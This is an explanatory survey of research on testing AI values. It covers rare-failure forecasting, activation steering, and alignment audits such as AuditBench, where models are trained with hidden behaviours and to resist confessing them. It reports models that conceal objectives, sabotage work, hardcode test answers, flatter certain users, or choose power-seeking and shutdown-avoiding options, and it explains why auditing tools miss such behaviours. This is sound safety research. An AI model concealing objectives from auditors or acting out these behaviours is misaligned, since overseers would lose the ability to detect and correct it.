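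Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, released in 2024 or 2025, scored 0.30 on average over about 105,000 trials, and all scored below 0.5. They followed the surface preference about 70% of the time, which is more often than confusion alone would explain. Showing them 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. An explicit instruction to go by the deeper value raised the average to 0.33, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because the reasoning kept mentioning the surface features. Scores for individual values ranged from well below the average for keeping promises and other duties of fidelity to 0.51 for tradition.

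Ashkinaze and colleagues also checked the materials with human participants, who predicted the intended choice 91% of the time when told which value a user held. The models had a harder task, so 91% isn't a human score on the benchmark. Following the value also may not always be correct. Someone who has picked the formal assistant 40 times may really like formality, and as Ashkinaze and colleagues concede, values don't always guide choices. Comparing models or prompts is therefore more informative than measuring how far a score falls below 1.

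The benchmark measures what a model infers about a user, but a tester could use the same design to study the model's own values. An assistant that tells users the truth and one that tells them what they want to hear will give the same answers as long as the truth is welcome. Santos-Grueiro suggests testing cases in which agreeing with the user is predictably wrong, because the two assistants would then answer differently. In the terms of the theorem, adding these cases enlarges the evaluation regime and removes one hypothesis from the indistinguishability set.

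A tester using this design cannot compare a model under test with the same model when it isn't being tested, because every trial is a test. The tester can vary the signs of testing, for instance by taking questions from real conversations, copying the exact system prompt that customers will get, and connecting tools that look like real ones. If the model still behaves well as these signs are removed one after another, the tester can rule out hypotheses that depend on them, but not hypotheses that depend on a sign nobody noticed.

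### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The 3/n bound treats every conversation as a pass or a fail, which discards much of the information. A request that the model is almost certain to refuse and one that it would answer harmfully once in 50 attempts may both count as passes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this difference using a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response to it shows the behaviour in question. Researchers can estimate this by sampling many responses to the query, or calculate it from the model's output probabilities when they are looking for one specific response.

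The forecast concerns the highest elicitation probabilities, much as a hydrologist uses the highest water levels of past years to predict a flood larger than any on record. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and find that the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In an invented example, suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

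In one set of experiments, Claude models received requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. The method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tried, 72% of such forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average query. The researchers also generated 100,000 system prompts for different assistants and gave multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than the alternative, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's choice between two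 written options may also differ from what it would do with real tools.

A different method reduces the number of samples needed for a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to produce an unsafe version, samples harmful responses from that version, and weights each response by how much less likely it was under the original. The researchers estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original would usually include no harmful response. The method requires access to the activations, so it is not a purely behavioural test. Some other methods start from the weights instead of from samples.

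All of these estimates depend on the choice of queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. They suggest building test sets from past use, which would also remove some signs of testing. However, people ask for new things as models improve.

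Extrapolation also depends on near misses. If a model becomes gradually more likely to give a dangerous answer as requests become more cunning, its answers to the most cunning requests in a small sample give some warning of what a larger sample will contain. Network B gives no such warning, because its outputs do not change as the inputs approach 100.

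## Value representations found inside language models

Researchers can record every activation a model computes while producing an honest answer. A pattern in these activations that accompanied honesty in many different situations would be a candidate for the narrow structure behind the model's honesty. Several groups have found such patterns for values, but they did so by running models on inputs they had chosen, which limits what researchers can infer from the patterns about other inputs.

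### From contrasting examples to a direction

The usual method starts with two sets of texts that differ in the value under study, such as honest and dishonest answers. Researchers run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer, usually in the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other to get a *direction*, which we can picture as an arrow from the typical dishonest answer to the typical honest one.

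Suppose, for illustration, that the list has only two numbers, where a real one has thousands. The honest answers average (5, 6) and the dishonest ones (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the same arrow shortened to length 1 is d = (0.6, 0.8). To score a new answer with activations h = (4, 2), we multiply the numbers in pairs and add:

d · h = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4

The honest average scores 7.8 and the dishonest average 2.8, so the new answer looks more like the dishonest ones. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but its weights usually come from an algorithm designed to separate the two sets as well as possible.

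The score might only correlate with honesty. If the honest answers happened to be longer, d may track length. Researchers therefore also change the activations while the model is writing. *Steering* adds a multiple of d. Adding 5d turns (4, 2) into (7, 6), which scores 9. *Ablation* removes the part of h that lies along d, which leaves (1.6, −1.2), with a score of 0. If steering makes the model more honest and ablation makes it less honest, then d has some causal influence on its honesty. *BACH-V* (2026) uses the same direction both to detect a value concept and to shift how often a model picks each option in a repeated choice.

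Steering a model strongly enough in any direction changes what it writes, so these experiments need a control. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) gave models requests that set two values against each other. For example, a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. Another model scored how well each answer preserved each value, from 0 to 100. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, switching from steering against a value to steering towards it changed the difference between the two scores by 59.0 points on average, compared with 3.2 for random directions. Directions built for a pair of values from experiments on other pairs changed it by 42.8 points, which suggests that different conflicts share some internal structure. However, some individual random directions also had large effects, and strong steering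 made the answers less coherent.

Steering is also less dependable than these averages suggest. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that later work has dampened early optimism about it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that the standard method pushes behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, and traced much of the problem to a few "sharp" directions, along which tiny changes cause large, erratic swings. These directions make up only 1–5% of the steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone reversed the intended effect on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. A vector can therefore raise honesty on average and still lower it in a particular conversation.

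### Values from training and values from a prompt

In the example of the two travel agencies, the same model was honest or misleading depending on its system prompt. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a value that comes from a prompt looks the same inside the network as one that comes from training. It compares the two for the ten basic human values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which include benevolence, power, tradition and security.

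The researchers collected 26,334 opening messages that people had sent to chatbots on subjects related to these values. The models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, answered under two conditions. In the first, the system prompt was empty, so that any value in the answer would come from training. In the second, the prompt told the model that it held a certain value, such as stimulation, and defined it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers in each condition into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. Subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first gave an "intrinsic" direction and a "prompted" direction for each value.

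The two directions for the same value partly overlapped. Steering with either one changed the models' answers to a questionnaire that Schwartz designed for people, and directions extracted from English conversations also worked in other languages. When Han and colleagues removed the part of each direction that lay along the other, steering became weaker, so the shared part seems to produce much of the effect. They also plotted the shared parts for all ten values in two dimensions, which captured 72.5% of the variation. Similar values lay near each other, roughly as in Schwartz's theory, which arranges the values in a circle with opposing ones on opposite sides.

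Almost any two directions have shared and separate parts, so finding both is weak evidence of two mechanisms. Better evidence is that the separate parts behave differently. The intrinsic part made the models' wording more varied. To study the prompted part, Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic direction from its prompted counterpart. The ten differences resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Steering along the average difference strengthened a value when the prompt asked the model to express it and suppressed the value when the prompt asked the model to suppress it. It also made models comply with harmful requests when the system prompt encouraged compliance, with success rates of up to 98% on a measure that allows nine attempts. The average difference therefore seems to control how closely a model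 follows its instructions, whatever they are.

For the travel agencies, this suggests that an inspector might be able to tell from the activations that an assistant's honesty depends on its instructions, though the study doesn't establish this for single conversations. The intrinsic directions may also be flawed. With an empty system prompt, the user's message largely determines which values the answer expresses. A question about volunteering, for example, will probably get an answer that expresses benevolence. Averaging over thousands of messages removes details peculiar to each one, but not a topic that regularly accompanies the value, so the intrinsic direction for benevolence may partly represent talk about charity.

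### A moral direction in judgements of grammar and price

A direction can also affect judgements unrelated to the value it represents. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic goodness. They wrote 68 sentences about acts ranging from very wrong, such as selling fake cancer drugs, to very good, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, and introduced varying numbers of grammatical errors. Another 68 sentences mentioned an irrelevant object of varying price, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist.

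People's moral and grammatical ratings of the first set were nearly uncorrelated (0.05), but some models' ratings mixed the two qualities. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in villages. The table shows how closely the models' ratings followed the quality they were supposed to measure and how closely they followed human moral ratings of the same sentences.

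| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices | Price ratings and human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
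| Gemini 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

Qwen priced the objects fairly accurately on their own, with a correlation of 0.78, but less accurately in a moral setting. Moral ratings stayed accurate in every model, so the moral setting interfered with pricing but prices did not interfere with moral ratings. The effect was weak or absent in the newer closed models, and all the models in the study date from early 2025 or before.

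Cho and colleagues then extracted a direction for each kind of goodness from 48 pairs of contrasting sentences and removed the moral one while the models gave their ratings. In the notation used above, they replaced h with

h′ = h − α (d · h) d

where α = 1 deletes the component along d and α = 2 reverses it. As a check, they first tried this on moral judgements of separate scenarios from earlier psychology papers. Qwen's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68, so its moral judgements did depend on the direction. Its grammar ratings improved, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55.

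This is good evidence that the moral direction caused some of the interference, but removing it was only a partial fix. The 0.55 comes from the layer where the intervention worked best, and it is still below the 0.78 that Qwen achieved without a moral setting. Removing the direction also damages moral judgement, so a developer could do it only for tasks where morality is irrelevant.

The readings also depended on the layer. In Qwen's early layers, the scores for moral and economic goodness rose together, but at layer 17 their correlation was −0.80. An inspector who looked only at layer 17 might conclude that Qwen prices things lower when they appear beside good deeds, but it actually rates their prices higher.

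Cho and colleagues point out that if values overlap inside a model, training one may disturb others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) observed such side effects in models' answers but did not examine activations. They fine-tuned eight open models to favour answers expressing one of 15 values, and in the main experiments they also named the value in the system prompt. Inducing creativity also brought out innovation, and inducing justice brought out fairness. These pairs are near-synonyms, so the result may partly reflect a labelling model's choice of words. Word choice is a less likely explanation for the changes in how models responded to harmful requests. Models with induced honesty, empathy or respect for the law refused these requests more often than before, but models with induced creativity refused even less often than those with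 induced violence or deception.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the target value appeared in 2.8% of answers with no intervention, 4.5% with training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. Arora and colleagues measured refusals with both the training and the prompt, so the prompt may have caused much of the change.

### Is the direction the model's value?

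A direction in a model can detect moral goodness and influence moral ratings. Whether it is one of the model's values depends partly on what valuing is. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Robert Stalnaker's 1984 account of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If valuing works the same way, the direction could be part of the basis of a value but not the value itself. Two models with the same dispositions would then have the same values even if no direction in one matched any direction in the other, just as a vase and a house of cards are both fragile despite their different structures.

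*Representationalists*, by contrast, think that beliefs and desires are internal states. *AI Wellbeing* uses Jerry Fodor's conditions, which require such states to have content, have causal powers, and behave largely as everyday psychology describes. Cho and colleagues' moral direction meets the second condition, but it is less clear that it meets the third. In everyday psychology, someone who wants a thing tends to pursue it when they can, and the experiment measured only ratings. A person can judge something accurately without having the matching desire, as a retired fraudster may recognize dishonest schemes without minding dishonesty.

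Representationalists might also look for an AI's desires outside the model's weights. *AI Wellbeing* discusses agents in a simulated town, each of which combines a language model with a written memory. One agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do. The paper suggests that a sentence in the agent's memory could be its desire. Such a desire would be stored in the scaffold around the model, so someone could delete it without changing the weights.

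*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) draws a related distinction between representing an emotion and having one. A model can represent fear while attributing it to a character in a story or to the user, and steering that representation may change the text without showing that the model itself has fear. Zare proposes a stricter test for values. A value-like disposition should influence planning and action despite superficial changes in the situation, persist when the model has no approval to gain, and fit with the model's other commitments. Shifting a model's answers to a questionnaire is only a first step toward meeting this test.

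Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, rejects the search for one internal state. On his view, when we ascribe beliefs, desires and character traits to people, we describe their overall profile of dispositions to act, think and feel, not particular states inside them. He compares the opposite view to explaining how an unfamiliar car works by its cylinder heads and fan belts. The car might have another kind of engine, which would make the explanation wrong even though the car still speeds up when someone presses the accelerator. Likewise, if words like "belief" named internal parts, we might discover that nobody has beliefs. Owens thinks this is a reason not to understand the words that way.

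Part of his case comes from Stephen Stich, who pointed out that a mind might keep "two sets of books", with one system behind what a person says and another behind what the person does. Stich cited an experiment in which insomniacs took a placebo. Those who expected it to help took longer to fall asleep, apparently because they blamed their restlessness on troubling thoughts. Later they described troubling thoughts but denied that the pill had played any part.

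Owens's theory includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, which a language model may lack, but the argument about two sets of books doesn't need them. A model might have one structure behind its answers about honesty and another behind what it does with a customer's money. Han and colleagues tested their directions on questionnaires and written dilemmas, which would reveal only the first structure. Researchers could check for the second by steering the model along one direction and measuring both its statements and its use of tools. If only the statements changed, the direction would not fully explain the model's honesty, although "honest" might still describe the model accurately.

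If an inspector could somehow establish that no state in a model plays the part of a value for honesty, a representationalist would deny that the model values honesty, but a dispositionalist would look at how the model is disposed to behave. When a search does find such a state, both still need to know what it does in situations the experiment did not test.

### Readings on chosen inputs are samples

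Looking inside a model might seem to avoid the limits of behavioural testing, because the inspector no longer depends on the model's answers. But activations depend on the input x as well as on the weights W, just as answers do. At a given layer they are

h = g(W, x)

where g is the part of the program that runs up to that layer. A researcher who records h for a thousand inputs has a thousand samples of g. The directions come from samples too. *Steering Geometry* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a value direction as the average shift that steering produces in the activations over a set of prompts X. With a different X, the average may come out differently. Che and Wu similarly note that what they read for a value is a function of the current activation, not a fixed priority.

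The extra unit in the small network B stays at 0 for any input up to 100, so someone who records it on a thousand inputs between 0 and 100 will see only zeros, and will know no more about the input 150 than someone who saw only the outputs. The same holds for a language model with a deceptive mechanism that stays inactive in every recorded conversation. Ten thousand recordings without a trace of it put the same upper limit on how often it becomes active as ten thousand clean tests put on how often the model fails, and both limits apply only to conversations like those in the sample. If the mechanism depends on signs of testing, the recordings can miss it just as the tests can.

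Activations carry more information per sample than a pass or a fail. Che and Wu trained probes to predict whether an answer would violate a stated priority between two values, using only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes ranked a random violation above a random non-violation 79% to 88% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for a classifier that used the text. Such a probe might detect that a model is close to misbehaving on inputs where it still behaves well, but only if the failure builds up gradually, which B's does not.

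Interventions can reveal more than recordings because they can produce activations that no tested input produced. If someone forces B's extra unit to 50 while the input is 40, the output drops from 40 to −60. The experimenter learns what the unit does when active, but still doesn't know whether any input would activate it. In a language model, the experimenter also has to choose a direction in which to push the activations. Researchers usually get their directions by comparing activations on contrasting examples, and this comparison misses any mechanism that was inactive in all the examples. Auditors who use probes and steering to look for hidden behaviours face the same difficulty.

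In one part of their study, Han and colleagues examined the weights directly, comparing the outgoing weights of individual units with the value directions. They labelled units as shared, intrinsic or prompted if the angle was under 30 degrees. Outgoing weights are the same for every input, so they show which way a unit pushes whenever it is active. But the value directions came from sampled answers, and how strongly a unit pushes depends on the input. To work out from the weights alone when a unit would be active, someone would have to trace its incoming weights back through all the earlier layers.

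## AuditBench and the search for hidden behaviours in 56 models

An *alignment audit* is an investigation into whether a model has hidden or unintended objectives or behaviours. Auditors may question the model, read its activations, or both. They can check a suspicious finding by running the model again, but if they find nothing, they cannot tell from the audit itself whether they missed something.

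If airport screeners confiscate no weapons for a month, it could be because nobody carried one or because the screeners weren't paying attention. The authorities therefore send testers through with dummy weapons and count how many the screeners catch. Researchers can test the auditing of language models in the same way, by training a behaviour into a model and asking someone who doesn't know what it is to find it.

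The catch rate determines how strongly a clean audit suggests that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of new models have a hidden behaviour and that auditors never report one in a model that has none. If the auditors find nine out of ten hidden behaviours, a clean audit lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 1%. If they find only two out of ten, it lowers the probability to about 8%.

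### From human teams to auditing agents

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, and three of four human teams found it. Such exercises are hard to repeat, because few people have the expertise and nobody can search again for an answer they already know. In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore tried *auditing agents*, programs in which a language model decides what to investigate and uses tools to do so. Researchers can start any number of copies from the same point, without the answer, and measure how often a given tool helps.

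One of these agents had to find the objective from the human exercise, and could chat with the model, analyse training data and use interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent and the combining step always recognised a correct answer, four runs would have reached 43% (1 − 0.87⁴). The copies therefore probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining step sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer.

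Anthropic also built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with a model and brought out 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, although a person had to review the many conversations it flagged.

Anthropic judged that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds relevant documents in the training data, were key to finding the hidden objective. In one run, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this. But Anthropic drew these conclusions from a single target model, which it had also used while developing the agent.

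### Fourteen behaviours, trained in four ways

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of targets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third withholds information from users who might harm animals. To find a behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances, an auditor has to find its stimulus as well as its manifestation.

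The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. A model trained on these documents shows the behaviour when its prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

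At first, many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked. According to a summary that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and models trained on documents on about 51%. An auditor would learn little from practising on models that confess so easily, so the researchers trained all of them further to discourage confession. The milder training used only examples of answers that gave nothing away. The stricter training also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it made the models less likely to reveal their behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

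The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

This scoring is generous in that it doesn't penalise wrong guesses. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates also don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none, which matters in a real audit.

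### Tools that change the question and tools that read the model

The investigator could always chat with the target and write its system prompt. In 12 of the 13 settings, it had one additional tool.

Black-box tools use only the target model's inputs and outputs. *Prefilling* fixes the opening words of the target's reply, and the target continues from there. *User persona sampling* makes the target write the user's next message. *Text completion* drops the chat format and has the target continue a piece of plain text. The last two tools take the target out of the assistant role, in which it learned to hide the behaviour. The investigator could also read summaries of 50 conversations between the target and Petri, an automated auditing program.

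Three of these tools also came in a *scaffolded* version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together. The investigator can supply a hint about what to try.

White-box tools read or alter the model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is an additional network that breaks a list of activations into a small number of active features, each with a description such as "AI regulation". The *logit lens* converts the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would predict if the computation stopped there. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about activations it receives. Two other tools steered the target while it answered, one with a direction for honesty and the other with a direction towards the replies it gives when prefilling leads it to confess.

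Each of the three reading tools returned readings only for 50 generic prompts that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the investigator could not request a reading on a prompt of its own. A behaviour that none of the 50 prompts triggered might not show up in the readings, because activations recorded on chosen inputs are only samples, just as a model's answers are.

### What the investigator found

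The table gives success rates across all 56 models for the settings in which the overall rate is most informative.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Inputs and outputs | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Inputs and outputs | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | Inputs and outputs | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Inputs and outputs | 51.6% |
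| The same three without scaffolding | Inputs and outputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | Inputs and outputs | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Most of their advantage came from models trained on documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stricter training. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, so it makes sense that they would reveal it when asked to continue a document.

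White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with the milder training. The five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the confession direction did best. On conversation-trained models with the milder training, the white-box tools averaged 33.5%, within a point of chat alone at 34.4%. After the stricter training, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

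No tool did well on conversation-trained models with the stricter training. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 points.

Honesty steering failed. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. The researchers had computed the steering direction from a single pair of conversations that differed only in the final message, which was honest in one and dishonest in the other. A direction computed from so little data may represent the style of a confession as much as honesty.

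White-box tools helped the investigator identify the hidden behaviour in the model that opposes AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator identified it in the easiest version of this model in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because the list of active features included AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the investigator a subject to ask about. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, neither of which uses activations.

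None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. On the versions with milder training, scaffolded user persona sampling exposed the flattery in 15 of 16 runs for the document-trained model and 14 of 16 for the conversation-trained one. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then introduced itself the same way and saw the difference in treatment. The generic prompts used for the activation readings may not have contained anything that triggers the flattery.

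In the forum discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter was surprised that white-box tools did not keep working after the models were trained to resist questioning, since the training did not target internal inspection. The commenter called the result a "meaningful negative update" on this kind of interpretability for auditing. Another agreed, but thought the result counted mainly against current methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what access to a model's internals makes possible. The tools may have become less useful partly because the investigator usually follows up a lead by questioning the target, which can answer evasively.

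A later paper, *Introspection Adapters* (2026), presents small sets of additional weights that train a model to describe behaviours it has learned, and reports better results on AuditBench than any of the black-box or white-box tools. Other researchers have examined how fine-tuning changed the weights.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

Before running the investigator, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool separately. They gave a tool's output to a model and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, or asked a model that already knew the behaviour whether individual outputs pointed towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the investigator. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

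Agents often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. On the behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably exposed in document-trained models, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helps because it makes these choices for the agent.

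A tool can also distract the agent from a method that was working. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries. They identified the user-deferring model more often than investigators with chat alone (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but identified the model that cares about animals less often (37 of 64, down from 60).

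Finally, thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than recognising evidence for it. One of the 14 models writes programs that contain the expected answers to the tests instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong hint to anyone who knows the answer. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find the behaviour. In another case, the Petri summaries described the implanted behaviour, which was growing more and more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the investigator read it as a wish to please the user.

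Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found a similar loss of evidence in a blind audit of five models. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide the sabotage, and left the other two benign. An automated auditor tested all five, and a human researcher who read its highest-scoring conversations classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

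The auditor's summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the auditor condensed thousands of conversations into one report. There, frequent minor misbehaviour, some of it by the benign models, hid the sabotage. A higher average score would not have been a reliable sign of sabotage either, because the two benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. Audits of real models have to cope with innocent faults like these, but AuditBench allows ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones.

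### Why the two projects disagree about interpretability

Anthropic's 2025 project found that interpretability was key to success, but AuditBench found that it helped only on some targets and never as much as the best black-box tools. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the projects differed in several ways.

One difference is that Anthropic's investigator searched for a single objective in a single model. That model probably resembled AuditBench's document-trained models, because Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on documents from that 2025 exercise. Their white-box tools also helped on the document-trained models. If AuditBench had contained only those models, with the milder training, its conclusions about interpretability would have been more favourable.

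The projects also combined tools differently, which matters because an activation reading that suggests a subject is much more useful to an investigator who can look the subject up. In 2025 the agent could form a hypothesis from an activation reading and check it by searching the training data. AuditBench's investigator had one extra tool per run and no access to the training data, so it had to check its hypotheses by talking to the target, which had learned to conceal the answer.

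AuditBench also compared interpretability with stronger alternatives. The scaffolded tools, which did best, tried up to 100 inputs at once. It is unclear how valuable interpretability would have seemed in 2025 if the agent had had a tool like that.

Neither project fully separated development from testing. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed its agent on the same exercise it used for the test. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including the easiest version of the model that opposes AI regulation. The sparse autoencoder's success with that model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the filter for its output partly by how well it worked there.

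AuditBench gives better evidence of how interpretability tools perform on their own, because it covers far more models and runs. It doesn't refute Anthropic's finding that these tools are valuable when combined with training-data search. Testing AuditBench's investigator with both tools, and then with each one removed in turn, would show whether the combination explains the difference between the two results.

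### What implanted behaviours can and cannot show

Researchers call models with implanted behaviours *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. They can show that an auditing method fails. If an investigator with every available tool can't find an implanted behaviour, developers have little reason to trust a clean audit of a model whose behaviour arose by accident. A success is harder to interpret, because the method may rely on features that only implanted behaviours have.

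In discussing the limits of their benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a narrow subject seems to change a small and easily read part of a model's internal activity. A value that emerges gradually from ordinary training could be more diffuse.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the readability of a quirk depends on the way a model was trained to have it. They used seven training methods to produce 61 small models, each with about a billion weights and one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how readable the quirk was should then come from the training method rather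 than the strength of the behaviour.

For one of the seven methods, the researchers repeated a late stage of the original training of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, and altered some of the data so that it expressed the quirk. Compared with adding the quirk afterwards, this is closer to how a model might pick up an unwanted preference by accident. With activation oracles, steering and two versions of the logit lens, quirks were often harder to read from these models than from the others. They were generally much harder still to read from models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The other training methods had no consistent ranking, because the order changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

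The quirks were harmless and the models tiny, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a model with 70 billion weights. But the experiment shows that an interpretability tool's score can depend heavily on a choice unrelated to the tool. In models trained on medical questions, *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise reports a correlation between measures of a model organism's realism and the performance of auditing methods on it, although it doesn't establish that realism causes the difference.

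Behaviours that nobody implanted provide a more direct test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of odd responses that models gave to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 was given a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts, so the original names seem to have caused it.

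The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help predict such results. A predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the model's behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models, but here none led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

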